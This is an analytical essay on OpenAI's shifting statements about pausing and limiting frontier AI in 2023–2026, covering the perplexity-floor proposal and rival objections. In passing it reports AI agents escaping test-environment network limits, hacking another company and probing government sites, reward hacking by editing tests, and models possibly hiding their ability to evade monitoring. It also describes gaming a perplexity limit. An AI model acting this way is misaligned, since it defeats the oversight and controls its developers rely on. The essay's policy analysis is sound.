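By the time Pachocki warned of an avalanche in November 2026, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models twice that year. In 2023 Altman thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. He left this out of *The Gentle Singularity*. The idea came back gradually, first as a question for the world and later as something OpenAI would have to do itself.

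### From a question to a forecast

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treated whether to slow down as an open question that safety research could help the world answer as AI approached recursive self-improvement. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This rule covers only deployment, so a laboratory could follow it and still train such a system for its own use.

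Altman was more definite in *Our principles*, in April 2026. He expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and rival developers to make sure serious problems were sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work". He was now predicting slowdowns, and they would affect OpenAI's research as well as its products. The problems could be "societal" as well as technical, so mass unemployment might in principle be a reason to stop. But he didn't say who would decide that a problem was sufficiently solved. He had also left this out of his 2023 promise to reconsider continuous deployment.

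In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources into safety. Altman told Time that it was a good time to slow down.

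At the start of September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, he told Axios that from then on OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He also said that things had "gone quite well so far" and that he didn't want to sound "too doomer". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days. The release is consistent with his remark, because a company whose safety work is going well can still release a great deal. One can only test the claim when a model is ready before the safety work is.

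In an essay a few days later, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders have to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act, and a weak model may not be able to do that. But he thought this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) puts that line at the top.

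The defence argument is harder to answer than he made it sound. If five laboratories agree to stop at some level and a sixth does not, the five will eventually be defending the world with weaker models than the attacker's, unless they can stop the sixth or resume in time. The argument is weak while everyone capable of passing the limit has agreed to it, and gets stronger as the number of capable outsiders grows.

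In an interview Fortune published on 15 September, Altman set a stricter standard. He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. Including training is important because it prevents a company from building a dangerous model first and then arguing about whether to sell it. It also means the company has to rely on evidence from weaker models, since the new one doesn't exist yet. The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

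### The September pause

On 25 September, ten days after the Fortune interview, OpenAI paused again. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its latest generation of models. It also stopped running them with tools, which let a model search the web or operate other software. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models continued as normal.

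Five days earlier, an agent in training had got around the network restrictions on its test environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this less serious than the earlier incidents, but decided to begin a new training run, with more measures to keep the model to its task, rather than resume the old one.

OpenAI announced no end date for the pause. It told the Associated Press that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the pause as the second halt in three months.

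Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI presumably lost the computing power it had used on the abandoned run, along with some of its lead. A month's pause would put a rival that was three weeks behind in front, but would hardly matter if the rival were a year behind. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models throughout, so the pause probably did little harm to its current business.

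The pause is still better evidence of a change than any of the statements, because OpenAI gave something up. In February 2023 Altman had only predicted that developers would slow down, and in March he had rejected calls for a pause. But OpenAI stopped after an accident, as an airline grounds its planes after a crash. That doesn't show it would take the harder step of stopping for a very capable model that had caused no trouble.

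The laboratories slowed down separately, each in response to its own accidents. Anthropic, which had its own escapes that summer, moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead of China.

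### A scale for the limits

Rival companies need a shared measurement to decide when they should all stop, and safety cases and pauses don't provide one. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed such a measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that much of modern AI comes down to training a very good compressor of text. A result of Claude Shannon's implies that compressing and predicting are the same skill, so the better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file needed to store it. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, a computer can store that token in one bit. If the model gives it 1/16, storing it takes four bits.

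Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability of each token. Raschka explains that it uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Raising e to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect guessing among.

| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity |
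|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 |

The last row comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the conversions are simple arithmetic. In that range, a model would be about as unsure of the next token in OpenAI's code as someone calling a coin toss. If the loss keeps falling by the 0.156 a year that Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, it would take five or six months to go from 0.76 to that range. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, it would take about three years.

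Pachocki had a further reason to expect faster progress from 2027. 新智元's *OpenAI首席科学家罕见预警！AI预训练大爆发在即，人类必须设立停止点* (2026), an account of an interview with Pachocki, reports that OpenAI's researchers had been giving unsolved mathematical problems to their internal models for more than a year. At about 0.76, the models began to solve them one after another, including some the researchers had worked on themselves. Pachocki thinks deep learning also contains many undiscovered tricks, such as a small change to a training method that makes a model smarter with the same computing power. The internal models already suggest starting points that researchers hadn't thought of and help turn vague ideas into workable plans. If they begin finding these tricks too, each discovery produces a model that is better at finding the next one.

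The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but ideas in deep learning are harder to test. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so 10,000 agents can try 10,000 approaches and keep the one that works. Researchers can only find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it. They can start with small models, but methods that help a small model don't always help a big one, and big runs take months and a large share of the company's chips. An avalanche in deep learning would therefore probably move more slowly than the one in mathematics, unless the models also become very good at predicting which experiments will succeed.

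### How a perplexity limit would work

Because lower scores are better, a limit on perplexity is a floor. Pachocki's proposal has roughly five steps:

1. Developers measure how well their models predict text after pretraining, and share the results.
2. They agree on a level below which nobody will go, "based on perplexity and other measurements".
3. They name a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.
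4. Nobody crosses the limit until developers reach the milestone. Meanwhile they test models in common ways and check each other's safety claims.
5. They set a lower limit with a harder milestone.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives one example of what might count as progress in monitoring. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and developers use other software to check those steps for signs of trouble. Pachocki wants a better version of this monitoring before models advance much further. In the later interview, he said more bluntly that the industry needs a stopping point and that nobody should train what they can't control.

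An agreed floor would limit how capable a system could become before the safety work was done, rather than set a yearly cap as Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had suggested in 2023. A developer could go as fast as it liked until it reached that limit, and would then have to stop until the work was finished, whether that took a month or ten years. Strictly applied, this would make OpenAI "paced by" alignment in the sense Altman had described to Axios.

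Limiting perplexity also has an advantage over limiting computing power, which Altman had proposed in February 2023. Better methods can get around a cap on computing power, but not a cap on perplexity, at least in pretraining. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus made this point, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped laboratories would agree on common limits.

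### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

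They proposed two principles: superintelligence should be subject to evolving limits on how much smarter than people it becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Their most interesting argument is that alignment isn't enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". In June 2025 Altman's plan was to solve alignment and then distribute superintelligence widely. On the new view, someone could solve alignment and still have good reason not to build the most powerful system they could.

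An imaginary case shows why. A government asks an aligned superintelligence how to run the economy, and it recommends 4,000 changes to the law, which work. The next year it recommends 9,000 more. No official can follow them, but the officials approve them because the last ones worked. The superintelligence hasn't disobeyed anyone, but the officials no longer decide very much. A limit would keep the system's proposals understandable to people who might want to reject them. It would also mean giving up some of the benefits, which may be why Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

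They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people, while log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. No point on the log-perplexity scale corresponds to human capability, or to twice human capability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, nobody can be confident about which abilities will appear at 0.70, which one would need to know to choose the limit.

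The idea that limits may loosen as people become more capable also needs care. Suppose AI may work at most ten times as fast as the best human experts, and AI assistants then make those experts five times as fast as they were. If the rule compares AI with assisted experts, AI's own help has raised the limit to fifty times the speed of an unaided expert, although nobody has improved the safeguards. Comparing AI with unaided people avoids this, but then people's new capabilities would hardly loosen the limit at all.

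### Is it a limit at all?

The proposal contains no number. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also didn't say who would check whether laboratories followed the rules, or what would happen to one that broke them. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That seems too harsh, because somebody has to propose a kind of limit before anyone can negotiate its level, and publishing the scores made it possible to discuss levels. But the founders had been more specific in May 2023, when they wanted an international agency with the power to inspect. They said less about enforcement in 2026, after two pauses and with much more capable models.

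Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) want much stronger measures, but they respond to Downes's critics in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think the leading companies could start with a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than today's best for at least the next few months. They would set the first limit there because they think it is already clear that AI should slow down. A reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set and judge the results, and the companies could improve the standard as they found its faults.

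OpenAI could also choose a number for itself without anyone's agreement. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind. But according to Stanciuc, Altman had said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI sets its own minimum standard and asks for a stricter common one. It hadn't published such a minimum for perplexity by early December.

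### What the measure misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool, but had three objections to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the numbers behind the first objection. The scores are from the index Anthropic uses for overall capability.

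| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a freeze at GPT-4's level in 2023 would still have let OpenAI build nearly everything it released in those years, including its first reasoning models.

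Larsen and colleagues go further and find it plausible that the later stages of training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then most likely build smarter AIs without breaking the perplexity limit. They conclude that the limit is incomplete rather than harmful, and that a durable slowdown would also need other measures.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

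Anyone would notice an infinite score, but a subtler version also works. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of e⁻²⁰, about one in 500 million. Each then contributes 20 nats, which adds 0.2 to the average. A model with a true score of 0.70 would score about 0.89 and appear slightly better than GPT-4. An auditor could catch this by reading the training data and code, or by briefly retraining the model to use Z again. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice crude cheating, but warn that when a company changes its training method for ordinary reasons, it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

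Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 760 nats, but one company's software divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800. The first company would report 0.76 nats per token and the second 0.95. The simple solution is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens and to test every model on the same text.

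The third objection is the most serious because it suggests the limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. When the software has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it. For example, a model rewarded for passing a set of programming tests might discover that it can edit the tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of practice, and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

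Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability once training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. Kaplan's measures are closer to the danger but harder to turn into one number that rivals would accept, particularly the ability to evade monitoring, which a model may be able to hide.

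### Progress that waits behind the limit

A floor on perplexity would stop companies from training better models, but they could still work out how to train them. Suppose the floor is 0.76 and holds for a year, during which a company uses small experiments to find one method a month that would lower the loss by 0.01. When the floor is lifted, the company uses all twelve methods at once, and its next model scores 0.64. That single training run crosses the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, which people would have met over several months without the limit.

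This is the overhang argument applied to ideas instead of chips. In 2023 Altman used the chip version to explain why an early AGI would be safer. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement would catch up very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers can avoid the jump by lowering the floor gradually, by 0.01 a month in the example. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well as large training runs. This would address the source of the overhang, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre.

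### Whom a limit would hold back

When the leading company in an industry asks for limits, its rivals may suspect that it wants to protect its lead. Whether a limit would protect that lead depends on the form the limit takes. Suppose the leader's best model has a loss of 0.76, the rival's has a loss of 0.84, and each company can lower its loss by 0.08 a year.

| After one year | Leader | Rival | Time for the rival to reach 0.76 |
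|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.68 | 0.76 | One year |
| Floor at 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | One year |
| Loss may fall by at most 0.02 a year | 0.74 | 0.82 | Four years |

The rival catches up under the floor, whereas under the speed limit the gap between the scores stays the same and the rival needs four years to reach the leader's present position. The suspicion is therefore more justified for a speed limit than for the floor Pachocki proposed. A floor could still favour the leader if the leader had already trained a model beyond the limit and could keep using it, or if only the richest companies could afford to produce the evidence needed to pass the next threshold.

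OpenAI's behaviour counts somewhat against the suspicion. Pachocki conceded that publishing the scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and both of its pauses slowed only OpenAI. But we can't tell from either fact how OpenAI would vote on the details of a common limit.

### "How fast and how far"

On 6 December, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, released a podcast in which Altman discussed the limits he wanted on AI self-improvement. He called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had come to support a cap with regret. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would turn out well for humanity, and that he thought laboratories would have to agree on "how fast and how far" it should go.

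In the same conversation he said humanity was on "the eve of the singularity". In July he had said we were already in it, another sign of how loosely he uses the word. He was as excited as ever about what the next models might invent, and mentioned new chips, nanobots and space elevators.

A limit on how far would resemble Pachocki's floor, while a limit on how fast would be more like the yearly cap of 2023 and would have to apply inside the laboratory, to the rate at which a company's own AI improves its successors. Perplexity measures only part of that rate. Kaplan's third measure, how much AI is speeding up AI research, comes closer. Lorica thinks the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Two days before the podcast, Kaplan had written that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Altman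 went a little further, since a process can be under human oversight and still move too fast to correct. He did not say how fast would be too fast, and OpenAI still planned to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028.

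## Why the statements changed: new evidence, different audiences and commercial interest

In March 2023 Altman told a newspaper to expect a very slow takeoff, and by November 2026 he wanted limits on how smart AI may become. One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds because of new evidence. They see new models months before anyone else, and they should revise their forecasts when a method works better than expected. If so, their statements should change soon after strong results and in the direction the results point. Since evidence doesn't always suit the company, some of the changes should also go against its interests.

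Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's leaders were talking to different people. A senator, an investor and a podcast host ask different questions, so a leader can give each of them a different honest answer without having changed their mind. If this explains the changes, statements from the same month should differ by setting.

Another possible explanation is that the statements served OpenAI's business. Its leaders need not have been lying, since people whose company depends on a belief tend to find good arguments for it. If this explanation is right, the statements should change with OpenAI's fundraising, contracts, lawsuits and rivals.

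| Statement | Capability result | Business event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, 11 days earlier | A $6.6 billion funding round closed 9 days later |
| January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | OpenAI presented o3, a stronger reasoning model, 16 days earlier | OpenAI announced a plan to restructure 9 days earlier |
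| June 2025: the takeoff has started | OpenAI had released o3 two months earlier | OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over the restructuring |
| February 2026: takeoff will be faster than Altman had thought | OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster | OpenAI announced new funding at the end of the month |
| November 2026: superintelligence needs limits | AI had solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn | Anthropic announced a delay to its next model on the same day |

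Every statement has a match in both columns, so the timing fits learning and business equally well. This is to be expected because both kinds of event are frequent. If OpenAI had a funding round, a contract revision or a major court date every four months, about 70% of randomly chosen dates would fall within six weeks of one. New models come out at least as often. The direction of a change and what OpenAI stood to lose by it are better tests than its date.

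### Reasoning models and January 2025

On 4 December 2024 Altman told a business audience at The New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath reported in The Verge that Altman expected "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. A month later, on Grant's podcast, Altman said that a fast takeoff lasting a few years was more possible than he used to think.

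Between the two remarks, OpenAI presented o3. It solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had managed about 2%. It came only three months after o1, whereas GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3. A company can repeat the reinforcement learning behind such models without first building a much bigger data centre, which is a good reason to think takeoff could be faster. Both the date and the direction of the change therefore fit the explanation that new evidence changed the statements.

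But Altman may have known much the same things on both occasions, because OpenAI must have had some of o3's results by 4 December and podcasts often come out weeks after they are recorded. His statements could also have differed because he was reassuring business leaders in one and speculating with a psychologist in the other.

OpenAI also gave up nothing by making the January statements. Saying it knew how to build AGI was helpful when it was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars. The explanation that its leaders changed their views as they learned more has better support in 2026, when the company acted against its commercial interest by abandoning a training run after an accident and publishing figures that showed its rivals where it stood.

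### The price of AGI

For several years, what counted as "AGI" had financial consequences for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies", so that no single investor would own the most powerful systems. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019 until the clause ended.

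| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, almost word for word | OpenAI | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to earn the early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and Microsoft loses its exclusive rights |
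| April 2026 | No longer matters | Nobody | Nothing |

The 2019 definition became public only in 2026, when the contract appeared as a trial exhibit (Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The $100 billion test comes from The Information's reporting. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the older definition rather than a replacement, and notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

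A contract like this gives each side a stake in when AGI is declared, even before anyone has built it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The October 2025 revision addressed this by requiring the panel to verify any such declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, at a rate Quartz (2026) gives as 20%. On annual revenue of $25 billion, OpenAI's last reported figure in April 2026, that would be up to $5 billion a year.

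OpenAI's leaders did not push for an early declaration of AGI while the clause was in force, which is evidence against money having driven their language. In January 2025 Altman denied that OpenAI had built AGI, and later that year he called the term not very useful. His looser description of AGI in *Three Observations* set a bar that would be easier to clear, but he said in a footnote that he did not mean to alter or interpret the definitions in the Microsoft agreement. Good software agents that needed supervision wouldn't have qualified as AGI under either version of the contract anyway.

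The clause may also have influenced him less directly. OpenAI was trying to renegotiate with Microsoft, and the two companies could more easily agree to remove a clause about AGI if AGI is one step in a long series and "matters much less" than people expected. The official statement of March 2025, which called AGI "just one point" along such a series, would have helped in those talks. OpenAI may also have believed it, since Altman had said much the same in early 2023.

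On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. About four months later, Brockman said AGI was here, although by then saying so no longer saved OpenAI any money. That counts against the idea that OpenAI used the word to escape its contract. But with the clause gone, he could also use the word to promote GPT-6 Astra without starting a dispute with Microsoft.

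### One month, several audiences

In May 2023 Altman asked US senators for a new AI law, but in London he objected to one that the European Union would soon pass. On the 16th he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable AI systems. On the 22nd he and his co-founders proposed an international agency in a post on OpenAI's website, and on the 30th he signed a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These three statements were consistent, but in London he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days.

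Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, before a different committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style system that required companies to get approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz phrased the question in a way that invited that answer, and a person can support light licensing but oppose a heavy scheme. Still, Altman had gone from asking for licences to warning against approvals, while AI had become much more capable and, by his own account, AGI was closer.

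Learning from experience can only partly explain this change. OpenAI had released many models in those two years without a catastrophe, and might reasonably have concluded that gradual release was working. But Altman had wanted a licensing agency because of much stronger systems than the ones OpenAI had released. A better explanation is that politics in Washington had changed. In 2023 senators of both parties were worried about AI, while in 2025 Cruz had called the hearing to discuss beating China. Less regulation also suited OpenAI commercially, so it is hard to separate the effect of the political change from that of commercial interest.

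Altman also sounds different on his own blog. His four main essays between September 2024 and June 2025, from *The Intelligence Age* to *The Gentle Singularity*, are mostly about benefits and never propose that developers slow down. OpenAI's official posts raise that possibility in February 2023, May 2023, November 2025 and April 2026. But the company's official safety statement of March 2025 doesn't mention slowing down together either. The subject disappeared from Altman's blog and the official posts at about the same time, so a difference between audiences can't explain the change.

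The setting seems to matter more for statements about the speed of takeoff. Altman told Reddit users that a fast takeoff had become more plausible, but nine days later he left takeoff out of *Three Observations*, a post on his blog. Faster, Please! called *The Gentle Singularity* a message "to an anxious public", and dwelling on the possibility of a very fast takeoff would not suit an essay meant to calm people.

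In April 2026 OpenAI's messages to the public, worried readers and its sales team differed more sharply, each suiting its audience. In its official principles, the company predicted periods when it would have to solve serious problems before going further. The same month, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman wrote on his blog that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric". OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its story "on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports both the blog post and the memo.

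In August, Altman told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, according to ThePrint. He also told the podcaster David Senra that month that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to disrupt the economy much sooner than it did. He now thought the transition would be "smoother and slower" because businesses change slowly, which he welcomed. He worried that people frightened of losing control of AI would give up too much liberty for safety, a remark that SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) described as a dig at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These remarks are compatible, because AI research can speed up while insurance companies take years to change their software. But TIME's readers and Senra's listeners would have come away with different ideas of what worried Altman.

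### Investors and Anthropic

OpenAI was worth $157 billion after the funding round of autumn 2024 and $500 billion a year later (Fortune (2025)). By the time of the trial in May 2026, it was worth $852 billion (Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*). No ordinary business plan justifies prices like these for a company that loses money, so investors had to believe in something like the future Altman was describing. He gave his September 2025 forecast of superintelligence in the same week he appeared at a huge data centre in Texas, which he called "just a small fraction" of what OpenAI was building. Spending on that scale is easier to justify if AI is about to make discoveries that people can't.

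It is harder to sell a product by warning of extinction. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, disagreed with critics who think such warnings are advertising because a product that could end the world must be powerful. In her memo, she treated fear as Anthropic's sales pitch and predicted that "our positive message will win". Altman was undermining that message when he talked about danger that autumn.

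On the other hand, OpenAI had been falling behind Anthropic despite its positive message. In April Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, against OpenAI's $25 billion. By August, ThePrint put the figures at more than $65 billion and roughly $40 billion. A company that is falling behind has less to lose from a general slowdown, and may want to look as careful as the rival that is taking its customers. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that Altman called for limits on 30 November, hours after Amodei had asked for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei had also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

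Altman can't simply have been copying Amodei, because Pachocki had proposed limits eight days earlier and in September had opposed scaling at full speed. Rivalry may explain why Altman and Brockman published that day, but it is much less likely to explain why they held the view.

OpenAI's planned share offering is a more interesting test, because postponing it might have cost the company money. In September 2026 Altman ruled out an offering that year, saying that OpenAI had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He had earlier told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for a while (The Decoder, *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*).

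OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay going public. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that Altman insisted on a valuation of $1 trillion, advisers were nervous about technology shares, OpenAI was making heavy losses and ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled. Waiting may therefore have cost little or nothing.

But Altman had given a similar reason three years earlier. In June 2023 he said OpenAI wouldn't go public because he might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). Nobody was expecting an offering at the time, so he wasn't making an excuse for a delay. The safety reason is probably sincere, even if market conditions made it easy to act on.

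### Emails and testimony

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The trial in spring 2026 made many of their private messages public.

Some of these messages support the commercial explanation. GeekWire read more than 200 documents and found a February 2021 email in which Altman told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, a senior executive at the time, testified that he had told her it was important to reach a revenue target of $100 million in 2022 so that Microsoft would keep investing. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and a month later Altman published his argument that building AGI sooner was safer. He was under pressure to move fast when he wrote it. But none of the documents GeekWire describes discusses the argument,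 and GeekWire warns that Musk's side had selected them to support its case.

Other evidence suggests that money didn't motivate Altman personally. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes a 2018 email in which he told Musk that he didn't plan to take any shares, because "I'm not doing this for the money anyway". But money isn't the only possible motive. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had complained to Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but in September 2024 he told staff it would change (Hays (2024), in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*).

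Altman testified that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking gun after two weeks of testimony. The judge thought the case would depend on whom the jurors believed, but they sided with OpenAI in under two hours, after its lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). Because the verdict concerned a deadline, it doesn't show whether Altman meant what he said about takeoff.

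The best evidence of why OpenAI's public forecasts changed would be its internal forecasts from the same weeks. If its researchers expected a fast takeoff in June 2025 while Altman was writing about a gentle one, he was tailoring his message to his audience. If they had expected a fast takeoff since 2023, o3 can't have changed their minds. The published exhibits are mostly about who would own and control OpenAI, and many are from before ChatGPT. Even a complete set of emails might not show whether someone believed something because it was useful or would have believed it anyway.

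### Can one take Altman at his word?

Many of the people who doubt Altman have worked with him. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on memos by Sutskever and Amodei, which it described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026)). Both men now run competing companies, but Sutskever did not when he voted to fire Altman. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus argued that the article was a reason for outside review, and asked whether anyone would want Altman alone deciding whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon.

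Altman writes that democracy should govern AI, but Platformer objected that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in Europe, and had backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from some liability for serious harm. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought Altman's call for calm was unconvincing after he had spent a decade raising alarm about AI.

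But the same column contains a good defence of Altman. In 2015, before OpenAI existed and with nothing to sell, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In Platformer's view, AI's new ability to find security holes in old software shows that the chief executives were being honest about new risks. Tobacco executives told Congress in 1994 that nicotine wasn't addictive, whereas Altman has told the public for years that his product might kill everyone. When an interviewer asked in September 2026 whether there was a 10% chance of that, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). This is a fair answer, though it also let him avoid giving a number that people could hold against him later.

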